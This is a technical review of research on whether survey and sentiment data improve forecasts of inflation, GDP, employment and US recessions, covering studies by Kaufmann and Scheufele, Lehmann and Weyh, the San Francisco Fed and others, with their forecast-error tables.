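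The inflation result is sensitive to the specification. With two factors, surveys raised the R² only from 0.28 to 0.38, and with four only from 0.29 to 0.34. Oddly, allowing a fourth factor lowered the full dataset's R² from 0.48 to 0.34, probably because the algorithm uses the factors to fill the many gaps in the survey panel, so adding one changes the others. Using balances instead of Carlson–Parkin means also lowered the full dataset's R², to 0.36. The output gap result was much less sensitive, with an R² of 0.85 with surveys and 0.61 without them when four factors were used. For employment growth, surveys added almost nothing with four factors.

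These regressions show that surveys contain information on inflation that is missing from 52 hard series. But none of the regressions included past values of the target, so they don't show that a forecaster who knows past inflation would forecast better with that information.

### Swiss forecasts up to two years ahead

The out-of-sample test has 50 forecasts, starting in the fourth quarter of 2002, and accounts for publication delays. The benchmark could use four headline indicators, all from surveys: the manufacturing PMI, its price index, an employment indicator from the KOF institute and capacity utilisation in manufacturing. Both the benchmark and the factor models could also include up to three past values of the target.

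The table gives each factor model's RMSE relative to that benchmark. One, two and three asterisks mark a significantly lower error at the 10%, 5% and 1% levels in a one-sided Diebold–Mariano test. The last column divides the RMSE with both kinds of data by the RMSE with hard data only, to show what the surveys added. Kaufmann and Scheufele did not test that ratio for significance.

| Target and quarters ahead | Surveys only | Hard data only | Both | Both relative to hard data only |
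| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inflation, 1 | 0.96* | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Inflation, 4 | 0.76** | 0.86 | 0.75** | 0.87 |
| Inflation, 8 | 0.84* | 0.86 | 0.83* | 0.97 |
| GDP growth, 1 | 1.02 | 1.19 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| GDP growth, 4 | 0.77* | 0.74* | 0.73* | 0.99 |
| GDP growth, 8 | 0.84* | 0.71* | 0.74** | 1.04 |
| Employment growth, 1 | 1.12 | 1.54 | 1.13 | 0.73 |
| Employment growth, 4 | 0.57* | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
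| Employment growth, 8 | 0.70** | 0.43*** | 0.59** | 1.37 |
| Output gap, 1 | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.69** | 0.67 |
| Output gap, 4 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.78* | 0.91 |
| Output gap, 8 | 0.75 | 0.62* | 0.69* | 1.11 |

Adding surveys to hard data improved inflation forecasts most at the one-year horizon, where it lowered the RMSE by 13%. It did not improve forecasts for the next quarter. For GDP, by contrast, surveys usually help most with the current quarter. This difference suggests that the gain for inflation does not come from the surveys' early publication.

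The comparison with the benchmark probably makes all the factor models look better than they are at longer horizons. Almost all of them beat it four and eight quarters ahead, whatever the target or data. But the benchmark could include any of four indicators with three lags each, with only 32 quarters of data at the start, and it tended to include more of them as the horizon lengthened, which made overfitting likely. The benchmark also included past inflation in only 10% of its year-ahead inflation forecasts. A plain autoregression, or just the average of past inflation, might have been harder to beat.

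The survey model still improves inflation forecasts when its specification changes. One year ahead, relative RMSEs were between 0.76 and 0.89 for versions with two or four factors, a stricter criterion, only monthly questions or only complete series. But 50 quarters cover only about twelve separate years, and one episode may have contributed a lot to the gain. Swiss inflation fell persistently as the franc appreciated after the financial crisis, and the factor model captured that fall. It missed the 2008 rise in inflation, which came mainly from oil.

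Data revisions matter for the other targets. Using 47 real-time vintages, Kaufmann and Scheufele found that the survey model's advantage two years ahead vanished for GDP growth (1.24) and nearly vanished for employment growth (0.97), but remained for employment growth one year ahead (0.65). For the output gap, the survey model improved to 0.73 at both one and two years, and both results were significant. Economists revise their estimates of the gap heavily, and surveys seem to help predict those revisions.

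### Which questions carried the inflation signal

Price questions were not clearly the most useful source of information on inflation, although they are the obvious one. For each type of question, the table shows the R² for inflation when Kaufmann and Scheufele removed that type from the full dataset, and the relative RMSE of forecasts that used only that type.

| Type of question | R² without it | RMSE using only this type, 4 quarters ahead | 8 quarters ahead |
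| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices | 0.38 | 0.83* | 0.78** |
| Capacity constraints | 0.35 | 0.81* | 0.86* |
| Labour market | 0.37 | 0.84* | 0.92 |
| Real activity (orders, output, demand) | 0.30 | 0.77** | 0.85* |

With every question included, the R² is 0.48 and the relative RMSEs are 0.76 and 0.84. Questions about real activity therefore forecast inflation a year ahead almost as well as the whole survey, while price questions do best two years ahead. One plausible reason is that firms short of capacity or staff raise their prices some time later. Most price questions cover only the next three months, so they have no special advantage in forecasting a year ahead.

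The ranking deserves little weight because, in the two-factor version, removing any one type of question changed the R² by at most 0.03. The information seems to be spread across the questionnaire, which is a reason to summarise many questions instead of looking for the best one.

### Do questions about normal levels explain the pattern?

Kaufmann and Scheufele attribute the contrast between the output gap and GDP growth to the many Swiss survey questions about levels relative to normal. They grouped the questions by time reference, so this explanation can be checked.

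The evidence on fit supports the explanation for the output gap, but not consistently for GDP growth. Removing questions about the current situation, which include judgements of capacity and staffing, lowered the R² for the output gap from 0.84 to 0.72. Removing questions with any other time reference had a smaller effect, and this was also true with two or four factors. Removing questions about change since the previous quarter lowered the R² for GDP growth from 0.63 to 0.59, as the explanation predicts, but made no difference with two or four factors.

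The forecasts fit this explanation less well. One quarter ahead, a model of the output gap that used only questions about the current situation had a relative RMSE of 0.95, compared with 0.78 for one that used only expectations. In GDP nowcasts, questions about past changes (1.25) did no better than questions about the current situation (1.22), and expectations (0.99) did better than either.

Wording alone should not have prevented the surveys from explaining growth, because the regressions could include lagged factors. They could turn a level into a change by giving this quarter's factor and last quarter's factor opposite signs. Overlap with the hard data is a simpler explanation for the GDP result, though the wording may well explain part of the success with the output gap.

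### Inflation gains from large datasets in general

*Forecasting Inflation in a Data-Rich Environment* (Medeiros, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2021) provides the best-known recent evidence that large datasets improve inflation forecasts, though it is not about surveys. Machine-learning models with many series forecast American inflation more accurately than the standard benchmarks, and random forests did best. The 2019 working-paper version used 122 monthly series that were complete from 1960 to 2015. With lags, four factors and past inflation, the models had 508 candidate predictors. The forecasts covered 1990 to 2015, and the benchmarks were a random walk, an autoregression and a version of the trend-and-noise model in which the size of the noise varies over time.

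Machine learning reduced the mean squared error by up to 30%, or the RMSE by about 16%, and the gains from random forests were largest in recessions and periods of high uncertainty. Machine learning also kept its advantage in a real-time test on 2001–15. These results differ from earlier, more sceptical research partly because inflation was less persistent after 1990, which weakens benchmarks that assume a wandering trend. Medeiros and colleagues reply that if this explained the gains, an autoregression or a factor model should also have done well, and neither did.

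The random forest relied most on detailed price indices, interest and exchange rates, employment and housing. The study sorts its predictors into eight groups, but surveys are not one of them, so its results can't show what survey answers contributed.

The extra data may not account for the whole gain. Medeiros and colleagues tried to separate the effect of variable selection from that of nonlinearity by testing two hybrids. One used trees to select the variables for a linear regression, and the other used a version of lasso to select them for a random forest. Both hybrids beat the ordinary random forest one month ahead but lost to it at longer horizons, so variable selection and nonlinearity both seem to matter. The right baseline for measuring what the other series add would be a random forest that uses only past inflation, like the one Goulet Coulombe and colleagues used in their tests.

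The American result does not hold in every country. *Inflation Forecast in Chile with Machine Learning Methods*, by Leal, Molina and Zilberman, used a similar approach and found that machine learning did not consistently beat an autoregression or the mean or median of past inflation. These simple methods were often the most accurate. For Brazil, Boaretto and Medeiros (2023) found that machine learning outperformed traditional time-series models, mainly in volatile periods.

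British evidence favours forecasting inflation from past inflation alone, at least for the next quarter. Phella (2020), in *Forecasting With Factor-Augmented Quantile Autoregressions*, forecast the whole distribution of inflation and GDP growth, one quantile at a time. To forecast the 90th percentile, for example, which inflation should exceed 10% of the time, the method weights each point of under-prediction by 0.9 and each point of over-prediction by 0.1. Phella used several weighting schemes to average models that contained past values, factors from a large panel and selected macroeconomic variables. For inflation, a model with only the latest inflation figure beat all the averages. For GDP growth, the two best weighting schemes beat a model that used every predictor.

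The test does not separate survey series from the rest of the panel, so it is evidence against averaged factor models but not against surveys. It is also compatible with the Swiss results, in which surveys hardly improved inflation forecasts for the next quarter either. British evidence on whether business surveys help a year ahead would be more informative.

### Hiring plans and employment growth

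The evidence on employment comes from surveys, and mostly from one question, in which the European Commission asks firms whether they expect their staff to increase, stay the same or decrease over the next three months. Lehmann and Weyh (2015), in *Forecasting employment in Europe*, tested the balance of answers as a predictor of employment in 15 countries. They weighted industry, construction and retail trade by each sector's employment, and left out services because that survey's history was too short.

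Their model contained up to four past values of employment growth and four of the survey balance. They estimated it on 28 quarters at a time and made 40 forecasts for 2005 to 2014. The benchmark was an autoregression with up to four lags.

| Quarters ahead | Countries where the survey model had the lower RMSE | Median relative RMSE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9 of 15 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 6 of 15 | 1.03 |
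| 3 | 3 of 15 | 1.16 |
| 4 | 1 of 15 | 1.17 |

The survey question covers the next three months, and almost all the gains are at that horizon. Nine countries had a gain at one quarter, and the Clark–West test was significant in all of them. The largest gains were in Finland (25%) and Sweden (15%), but the typical gain was very small.

The benchmark was also easy to beat. A simpler autoregression, fixed at one lag, was more accurate than the benchmark in 14 of the 15 countries one quarter ahead, presumably because 28 quarters are too few to choose and estimate several lags. The survey model beat this simpler autoregression in only four countries: Finland, Italy, Sweden and, very narrowly, the United Kingdom. Using the survey's third month instead of its quarterly average raises the number to six. Lehmann and Weyh write that their conclusion also holds against the other benchmarks, but their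 published forecast errors do not support this.

The usual summary, that hiring expectations improve employment forecasts in most of Europe, overstates the results of this test. But the test doesn't prove that hiring plans are useless, since the survey model had the same problem with lags. A fairer test would use one lag of employment growth and one survey reading.

Results differ widely between countries, and Lehmann and Weyh suggest several reasons. In Bulgaria and Hungary, the survey model was not significantly better at any time between 2007 and 2014. Firms there may have had less experience in predicting their staffing, or many may not have answered the survey. Firms anywhere can also plan to hire but fail to find suitable people.

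Sector coverage affects forecast accuracy in some countries. When Lehmann and Weyh limited the German target to sectors closer to those surveyed, excluding agriculture and many services, the relative RMSE one quarter ahead fell from 1.09 to 0.90. But the same change raised it from 0.95 to 1.16 in the United Kingdom. German hiring plans also beat the benchmark for total employment with an expanding estimation sample.

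The Swiss study also compares headline and detailed data. Its benchmark included the KOF employment indicator, a weighted average of 19 industry series. The 150 survey series did worse than the benchmark in nowcasts of employment growth (1.11) and in forecasts one quarter ahead (1.12). Much as with GDP, a headline index built for the purpose was hard to beat at the horizons where hiring questions should be most informative.

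### Unemployment

Hiring plans cover only part of what a forecaster of unemployment needs. The unemployment rate u depends on the number of people employed and on the size of the labour force, and for small changes

change in u ≈ (1 − u) × (labour force growth − employment growth)

Unemployment can rise even while firms are hiring. If the unemployment rate starts at 5% and employment grows by 0.2% while the labour force grows by 0.5%, the rate rises by about 0.3 points. Even a perfect survey of firms' staffing would miss this. Households supply the labour, so questions put to them, such as the Conference Board's on whether jobs are hard to find, may track unemployment better.

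There is much less research on forecasting unemployment. Lehmann and Weyh list four studies that used surveys to forecast unemployment rates, including work on Sweden, Norway and the euro area, and conclude that surveys improve the forecasts, especially in the short term. This supports adding a survey question to a model of past unemployment, but provides little evidence on whether hundreds of detailed series would do better than one.

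For the United States, the more demanding comparison is with new claims for unemployment benefits. The government publishes them every week, only days after the week ends, so a monthly survey offers no timing advantage. A convincing test would start with past unemployment and jobless claims in the core model, add one household question about jobs, and only then add the detailed series. Surveys could still improve the forecasts because claims measure layoffs, but unemployment can also rise when firms stop hiring, and people entering the labour market who can't find work often do not qualify for benefits. Whether survey answers reflect this early enough to improve forecasts remains an open question.

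## Predicting recessions with survey and news data

Many forecast users care less about the exact growth rate than about whether a recession is coming. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private research organisation, sets the official dates of recessions. Since 1979 it has taken about seven months on average to announce that one has begun. Surveys and news reports come out long before that, so they could give an early warning. But recessions are so rare that it is hard to tell whether a warning model works or only predicted past ones by chance.

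The most direct evidence comes from Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues at the San Francisco Fed, who compared soft and hard data using real-time vintages from August 1999 to May 2026.

### Scoring a yes-or-no forecast

The study's models estimate the probability that the economy will be in recession in at least one of the next six months. If a model issues a warning whenever that probability reaches 25%, the 316 months with known outcomes divide up like this:

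| | Soft data only | Hard data only |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warning, and a recession within six months | 23 | 17 |
| No warning, but a recession within six months | 20 | 26 |
| Warning, but no recession (false alarm) | 64 | 17 |
| No warning and no recession | 209 | 256 |

The share of correct predictions is a poor measure here, because a model that never predicted a recession would have been right in 273 months, or 86% of the time. The hard-data model was also right in 273 months, and the soft-data model in only 232.

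Forecasters therefore use scores that ignore the easy months, when a model correctly gives no warning:

- *Precision* is the share of warnings that were right: 17/34 = 50% for hard data and 23/87 = 26% for soft data.
- *Recall* is the share of target months that the model flagged: 17/43 = 40% for hard data and 23/43 = 53% for soft data.
- *F1* combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.44 for hard data and 0.35 for soft data. Warning every month would score 0.24.

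All three scores depend on the threshold. When Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues raised it from 25% to 50%, the soft-data model lost only 2 of its 23 correct warnings but 39 of its 64 false alarms. Its F1 rose to 0.47, while the hard-data model's fell to 0.21. Many of the soft-data model's false alarms at the 25% threshold therefore came from probabilities between 25% and 50%, and a forecaster can avoid these by choosing a higher threshold.

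The *area under the precision-recall curve* does not require choosing a single threshold. The forecaster lowers the threshold step by step, plots precision against recall, and measures the area below the curve. Suppose a model ranks five months by risk, and the months ranked first and third turn out to be recession months. Flagging only the first month gives a precision of 1/1, and flagging the first three to catch both recession months gives 2/3, so the area is about the average of the two, 0.83. Only the ranking matters, so halving every probability would leave the area unchanged.

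Billakanti and Shin (2025) explain in *At-Risk Transformation for U.S. Recession Prediction* that a perfect model scores 1 and random guessing scores the share of target months. In the San Francisco study, that share is about 0.09 one month ahead, 0.14 at six months and 0.20 at twelve.

Economists more often report the area under the *receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve*. This is the probability that a randomly chosen target month gets a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen other month, so guessing scores 0.5. The ROC curve plots recall against the false alarm rate, the share of non-target months in which the model warns. If π is the share of target months, then

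precision = π × recall / [π × recall + (1 − π) × false alarm rate]

When recessions are rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many false alarms for each correct warning. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives an example with a recall of 60% and a false alarm rate of 40%. Precision, the share of positive predictions that are correct, is 60% if half the cases are positive but only 33% if a quarter are.

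Lahiri and Yang (2023), in *ROC and PRC Approaches to Evaluate Recession Forecasts*, found the same problem with the yield spread, the gap between ten-year and three-month interest rates on US government debt. Depending on the sample, its ROC area for recessions starting within 12 months was 0.87 to 0.91, but its precision-recall area was only 0.50 to 0.60. At one threshold, the spread caught 92% of the target days with a false alarm rate of 25%, but only 36% of its warnings were right.

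ROC area and precision-recall area can rank models differently. In the San Francisco study, hard data had a higher ROC area than soft data at six months (0.850 against 0.747) but a lower precision-recall area (0.478 against 0.517). This can happen when a model ranks some recession months at the very top but others below many ordinary months. The top of the ranking matters more for deciding when to issue a warning.

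### How the San Francisco study works

The hard data are more than 130 monthly series from FRED-MD, a public database of American economic and financial data. Six of the nine soft series come from the University of Michigan survey and cover households' finances, business conditions, purchases of durable goods and expected unemployment. The other three are based on text: a newspaper index of economic policy uncertainty, an index of the tone of economic news, and a sentiment score for the Beige Book, the Federal Reserve's regular summary of reports from business and community contacts.

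For each month and forecast horizon, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues went through the same steps:

1. They took the data as they stood at the end of the month and divided them into six groups: real activity, housing, the yield curve, other financial indicators, inflation and soft data.
2. They summarised each group with scaled principal components, which give more weight to series that have helped predict recessions. They kept enough factors to explain at least half of the variation in the group.
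3. For each factor they used the latest value, the three months before it, and averages for four to six and seven to twelve months earlier.
4. They put these predictors into a *logit*, which keeps the predicted probability p between 0 and 1 by modelling the logarithm of the odds, log[p/(1 − p)] = Xβ. An elastic-net penalty shrank the coefficients, and its strength depended on how well the model had predicted outcomes in up to four earlier three-year blocks.

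The test is not quite real-time because it treats each outcome as known once the forecast window has passed, although the NBER usually announces recession dates much later. The model for mid-2008 could therefore be trained on a recession that the NBER had not yet announced. This mainly affects forecasts made during or soon after a recession, and it helps the hard-data and soft-data models alike.

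The grouping also limits what the study can show about business surveys. The study counts ISM's manufacturing indices as hard data and drops them from vintages with too short a history, and its soft group contains no tick-box survey of firms. It therefore tests whether household answers and text add to a large panel, but not whether hundreds of survey series would do better than nine.

### Gains up to six months ahead, and a mixed result at twelve

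The table gives the scores for models with hard data, soft data or both.

| Score and data | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision-recall area: hard | 0.610 | 0.531 | 0.478 | 0.315 |
| Precision-recall area: soft | 0.760 | 0.682 | 0.517 | 0.334 |
| Precision-recall area: both | 0.768 | 0.653 | 0.559 | 0.382 |
| F1 at 25%: hard | 0.500 | 0.491 | 0.442 | 0.436 |
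| F1 at 25%: soft | 0.489 | 0.491 | 0.354 | 0.372 |
| F1 at 25%: both | 0.656 | 0.592 | 0.500 | 0.296 |

Adding soft data to hard data improved both scores at horizons of up to six months. At horizons of one and three months, the nine soft series alone ranked the months about as well as the full dataset.

At twelve months, adding soft data raised the area from 0.315 to 0.382 but cut F1 from 0.436 to 0.296, below the score of either model alone. The area depends only on how a model ranks the months, while F1 also depends on the probability threshold. The combined model ranked the riskiest months better, but its probabilities were at the wrong level for a 25% threshold. With a 50% threshold, adding soft data barely changed F1 (0.233 without, 0.231 with). A forecaster who needs warnings a year ahead has little reason to add these series.

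Much of the success at short horizons comes from recognising recessions that have already begun. The NBER's dates imply that 25 of the 28 target months at the one-month horizon fall within a recession, and so do 25 of the 43 at the six-month horizon. Forecasters still find this useful because they do not know at the time that a recession is under way. But it is closer to nowcasting than to prediction, and it favours data published early.

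### Is the gain just early publication?

To find out, Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues gave the models better hard data than forecasters had at the time. One version added the figures published over the following month, which removes most of the publication delay. Another used today's fully revised figures. The table shows how much adding soft data raised the area under the precision-recall curve in each case.

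| Hard data used | 1 month | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As available at the time | +0.158 | +0.122 | +0.081 | +0.067 |
| With the next month's releases | +0.029 | +0.039 | +0.003 | −0.040 |
| Fully revised | +0.030 | +0.068 | +0.006 | −0.150 |

They conclude that early publication explains part of the gain, but that "timeliness is not the whole story" at horizons up to six months. The three-month result supports this conclusion, since more than half of the gain remains with revised data, compared with about a fifth at one month. At six months the gain falls from 0.081 to 0.006, too small to count as evidence of separate information. Almost all of that fall comes from adding the next month's releases, so the publication delay seems to matter more than later revisions.

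However, at six months, revised data raised the hard-data model's area from 0.478 to 0.503 but lowered the combined model's from 0.559 to 0.509, so the gain from adding soft data fell from 0.081 to 0.006. Two-thirds of that fall came from the combined model doing worse. More complete data should not make a well-estimated model worse, so the drop probably reflects unstable estimates based on very few recessions. If a score can move by 0.05 for that reason, neither gain is a precise measure of what soft data add.

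A different comparison supports the authors' reading more strongly. Soft data alone, as available at the time, scored higher than fully revised hard data at one month (0.760 against 0.670) and three months (0.682 against 0.562), and about the same at six months. Early publication cannot explain this, because the revised hard data have no publication delay. But the soft-data model has far fewer coefficients to estimate, so its advantage may not come entirely from better information.

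The real-time gain at six months also depends on the details of the model. Six alternatives to the baseline changed the penalty, the number of factors or the treatment of nonlinear effects. Across all seven models, adding soft data changed the six-month area by between −0.023 and +0.124. The gain at one month was always positive but ranged from 0.029 to 0.166. The gain was most dependable at three months, where it stayed between 0.079 and 0.149.

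### How hard data confirm or mute a warning

Three months from the study illustrate the effect of combining the two kinds of data in one model. The percentages are probabilities of a recession within six months.

| Forecast date | Soft data only | Hard data only | Both | Recession followed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September 2007 | 25% | 21% | 88% | Yes |
| March 2003 | 70% | 5% | 27% | No |
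| July 2022 | 61% | Near 0% | 13% | No |

In a logit, each group of data adds to or subtracts from the logarithm of the odds, so it multiplies or divides the odds. The combined forecast is therefore not an average of the other two. Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues estimated each group's contribution with *Shapley values*, which average a predictor's effect over every order in which the predictors could enter the model.

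In July 2022, when consumer sentiment was very weak, the combined model's baseline recession risk was 9%, or odds of about one to ten. Soft data multiplied the odds by about ten, which on its own would have raised the risk to 50%. Inflation also raised the risk, but housing, the yield curve and other financial conditions lowered it. Together, the hard data divided the odds by almost seven, bringing the risk down to 13%.

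Hard data can make false alarms milder without preventing them. In March 2003, around the start of the Iraq War, adding hard data lowered the estimated recession probability from 70% to 27%, but this was still above the study's threshold, so the month counts as a false alarm. September 2011, at 28%, is a similar case. In April 2025 the combined model reached 47% after the yield curve had begun to signal a recession, as the soft data did, but no recession followed.

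The jump in September 2007 is harder to explain as soft and hard data simply confirming each other. If the usual risk is 14%, and the two kinds of data are independent of each other once the outcome is known, probabilities of 25% and 21% would combine to about 36%, far below 88%. The model has no term that gives a soft warning more weight when hard data agree, so the jump must come from the larger weights on the evidence when the model was estimated on both kinds of data.

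Hard data also signalled the recession earlier than soft data. In August 2007, housing raised the combined model's estimated risk by about 15 percentage points and the yield curve raised it by about 11, while soft data added only 2. The estimated probability of recession rose from 8% at the end of July to 88% at the end of September. The warning was correct, but one case is not enough to tell whether such high confidence is justified.

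### Three recessions and nine soft series

The 43 target months at the six-month horizon come from only three recessions: 13 months from 2001, 23 from 2008–09 and 7 from 2020. No model could have been expected to predict the pandemic, and neither the hard-data nor the soft-data model did, which leaves two recessions for judging them. A model that flagged all 23 months from 2008–09 and no others would have an F1 of 0.70, higher than any model in the study at that horizon.

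Christiansen, Eriksen and Møller (2014), in *Forecasting US recessions*, also found that sentiment variables added a lot of predictive power to standard recession indicators and to factors from a large panel, including in out-of-sample tests. But the only recessions their study could cover that are not in the San Francisco sample are those before 1999, so it is only partly independent evidence.

Most of the soft-data sources are text, but most of the series are household survey answers, and these accounted for most of the improvement over hard data at six months. Without the Michigan questions, the combined model's six-month area was 0.461, slightly below the 0.478 from hard data alone. With the Michigan questions and no text, it was 0.543, close to the full model's 0.559. Text contributed more at twelve months, where removing all three text measures lowered the area from 0.382 to 0.329.

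The text measures may also benefit from hindsight. The newspapers and Beige Books were available at the time, but researchers introduced the three indices between 2016 and 2024, when they already knew how the earlier recessions had turned out. The version that uses only Michigan questions avoids this problem, and its gains at one and three months were nearly as large.

The Cleveland Fed's *Forecasting US Recessions in Real-Time Using Regional Economic Sentiment* (2025) tested how well Beige Book sentiment alone predicts recessions. A language model labels each sentence as positive, neutral or negative, and the index is the number of positive sentences minus the number of negative ones, divided by the total of the two. A simple average of the indices for the 12 Federal Reserve districts forecast recessions better than estimating a separate weight for each district or using the Beige Book's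 national summary. Evidence from GDP forecasts also suggests that averaging similar series is safer than estimating a weight for each. The average had an area under the ROC curve of 0.96 for the current month, but it gave three main false alarms after 2021.

### Would a small core model do as well?

Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues compared soft data with a large panel of hard data, which may not be the best benchmark. Billakanti and Shin tested a core set of ten hard indicators, including two interest rate spreads, employment, unemployment claims, industrial production and share prices, against a panel of 122 series. They turned each series into a yes-or-no flag for unusually weak values and used the flags in a logit with a ridge penalty. Their forecasts start in 1990 and predict whether the economy will be in recession exactly three, six or twelve months later, so their scores are not comparable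 with those of Petrosky-Nadeau and colleagues.

| Predictors | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Precision-recall area: 122 flags | 0.718 | 0.370 | 0.398 |
| Precision-recall area: 10 flags | 0.721 | 0.485 | 0.451 |
| Brier score: 122 flags | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.087 |
| Brier score: 10 flags | 0.057 | 0.088 | 0.117 |

The ten indicators ranked the months at least as well as the full panel, but did worse on the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for recession, 0 otherwise). Lower scores are better. Recessions filled 8.6% of the test months, so a constant forecast of 8.6% would have scored 0.078. That beats both models at six and twelve months, though nobody could have known the exact figure in 1990. A model can therefore rank months usefully even when its probabilities are unreliable.

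The ten indicators also benefit from hindsight, since Billakanti and Shin chose ones that earlier research had already found to work. When Billakanti and Shin used the original values and a method based on decision trees instead, the full panel ranked the months slightly better at every horizon, though the ten indicators had the better Brier score at twelve months. They also left out the Michigan sentiment index, so their results don't show whether soft data help. A more useful test for forecasters would add the Michigan questions to a core model of this size, using real-time vintages. If the gain at three months remained, a forecaster could get most of the benefit from fewer than twenty series.

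## When the link between surveys and the economy changes

Forecasters use past data to estimate how survey answers relate to growth or spending, then assume that the relation still holds. When it doesn't, forecasts can miss in the same direction for months or years. American consumer sentiment is the most closely studied recent case, but a similar problem has affected business surveys in Europe.

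### How a stable relation fails

Suppose a forecaster uses yₜ = a + bSₜ, where S is a survey reading. If the answers shift by δ points while the economy stays the same, every forecast is off by bδ. In the rule of thumb for euro area GDP, b is 0.1, so a 3-point shift in the PMI moves the growth estimate by 0.3 percentage points, about as much as the economy grows in an ordinary quarter.

Answers can shift because respondents start to read a question differently. In the earlier example, 30% of firms report a rise, 50% no change and 20% a fall. If the smallest change that firms report becomes one and a half times as large, the shares become about 19%, 69% and 12%. The balance falls from +10 to about +7 and the Carlson–Parkin mean falls by a third, although the firms' experience is the same.

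A new interview method can have a similar effect. Hsu (2024), who directs the University of Michigan survey, explains in *Methodological Improvements Begin with April 2024 Preliminary Release* that people may choose middle options such as "same" more often on a web form than on the telephone. They also tend to answer less positively without a friendly interviewer. Pew Research Center (2015) randomly assigned 3,003 Americans to telephone or web interviews with the same 60 questions. The two groups' answers differed by 5.5 percentage points on average, and the largest difference was 18 points.

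Extreme shocks weaken the link even if firms don't change how they answer, because an up-or-down answer does not record size. Suppose output changes vary across firms with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and every firm reports either a rise or a fall. The diffusion index is 50 when the average change is zero, 16 when it is −5%, 2 when it is −10% and close to 0 when it is −15%. The first five-point fall lowers the index by 34 points and the last by only 2. For the same reason, the PMI rule of thumb cannot give a growth estimate below −5%, which corresponds to an index of 0, but euro area GDP fell by about 11% in the second quarter of 2020.

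Adding similar series does not remove a shift that affects them all. Suppose each survey series measures the same signal with independent noise with a standard deviation of 10 points, and a change of method lowers every series by 9 points. The table shows the typical (root mean square) error in their average.

| Number of series | Without the shift | With the shift |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 4.5 | 10.0 |
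| 20 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| 200 | 0.7 | 9.0 |

Averaging the series removes the noise but none of the shift. A factor model estimated before the change would also give an error close to the one in the middle column, so a forecaster with 200 series would be more confident than one with fewer series, in a reading that is almost as wrong. To detect the shift, the forecaster needs data with a different source of error, such as another institute's survey or hard data.

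### Surveys and production data in 2008–09

A survey can also become more or less useful because the economy behaves differently. Mazzi, Mitchell and colleagues (2009), in *The Euro-area recession and nowcasting GDP growth using statistical models*, used real-time data to nowcast euro area growth on the last day of each quarter and again 15 days later. They had one month of industrial production data for the quarter at the first date and two at the second, and they forecast the missing months from past production.

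They published RMSEs for 2003 to mid-2009 and for the part before 2008. The last column of the table shows the RMSE for the six quarters from early 2008 to mid-2009, calculated from those two figures. All errors are in percentage points, measured against the first official estimate.

| Model | Days after the quarter | 2003–07 | 2008 to mid-2009 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Past growth only | 15 | 0.21 | 1.41 |
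| Production only | 0 | 0.23 | 1.03 |
| Production only | 15 | 0.20 | 0.86 |
| Economic Sentiment Indicator only | 0 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Up to two selected predictors, without production | 0 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Up to two selected predictors, production allowed | 15 | 0.26 | 0.90 |
| Up to three factors, small dataset | 0 | 0.21 | 0.83 |
| Up to three factors, 142 series | 0 | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| Average of over 1,500 small regressions | 0 | 0.23 | 1.17 |

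Before the recession, an autoregression, which uses only past growth, was about as accurate as any other model. During the recession every model did far worse, but those with current indicators lost much less accuracy than the autoregression. The most accurate regression in the table used mainly survey series and left out production. Mazzi and colleagues conclude that surveys became more useful relative to production, and that forecasters would have done better to ignore production figures even after their release. Bańbura and Rünstler, using data that ended before the recession, found instead that hard data largely replace surveys once the hard data are released.

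These results support using surveys in a sudden downturn, but they don't justify discarding current production data. Production alone, with two months of data, still beat the Economic Sentiment Indicator alone in both periods. Including production made the forecasts worse mainly because the Bayesian information criterion tended to select last quarter's production instead of the current quarter's, which was of little use in a collapse. When Mazzi and colleagues allowed three predictors instead of two, including production lowered the end-of-quarter RMSE for the whole period from 0.52 to 0.46.

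With up to three factors, the 142-series dataset, which added national survey detail, was no better than the small one, but with a single factor it lowered the RMSE for the whole period from 0.58 to 0.47. Averaging many regressions, usually a safe choice, worked badly in the recession because the average moved too slowly. Mazzi and colleagues expected the indicators' advantage over past growth to shrink again after the recession.

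### The PMI loses and regains accuracy

The ECB uses PMI-based regressions alongside a simple rule of thumb. De Bondt and Saiz examined the regressions' real-time nowcasts, made two weeks before the first official GDP figure. They left out 2020, when ECB staff had to adjust their standard tools. The errors were unusually large in 2021, then fell in 2022 and 2023 and gradually returned to about their 2016–19 level.

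The models underestimated quarterly growth by an average of 0.4 percentage points in 2021 and 0.3 in 2022, but their average error in 2023 was practically zero. De Bondt and Saiz attribute the earlier bias to the reopening of services, which the PMIs did not fully reflect, so the models underestimated services activity. They say supply disruptions partly offset this error by making the models overestimate industrial output. The composite PMI also leaves out retail trade, construction and government, and covers only the four largest euro area countries and Ireland.

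In 2022–23, the models and the rule of thumb had errors similar in size to those of the ECB staff projections. The models' errors were also comparable to those of the first official GDP estimate when measured against later revised figures. De Bondt and Saiz conclude that the PMI is still reliable, though they caution that each year has only four quarters. Unusually, the nowcasts became slightly less accurate as more monthly data arrived. The recovery shows that a relation can return after breaking down, so it is risky to discard a long-standing indicator after two bad years.

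### Did consumer sentiment ever predict spending?

American economists doubted the value of consumer sentiment long before the pandemic. In 1994 Carroll, Fuhrer and Wilcox found that the Michigan index added little to forecasts of household spending. Bram and Ludvigson (1998), in *Does Consumer Confidence Forecast Household Expenditure?*, extended the test to the Conference Board's index. Their core model contained four quarterly lags each of spending growth, labour income growth, and changes in share prices and a short-term interest rate. The table shows how many percentage points sentiment added to the model's adjusted R², a measure of fit with a penalty for extra coefficients, over 1968–96.

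| Index added | Total spending | Motor vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Michigan | −4 | +5 |
| Conference Board | +9 | +5 |
| Both | +13 | +21 |

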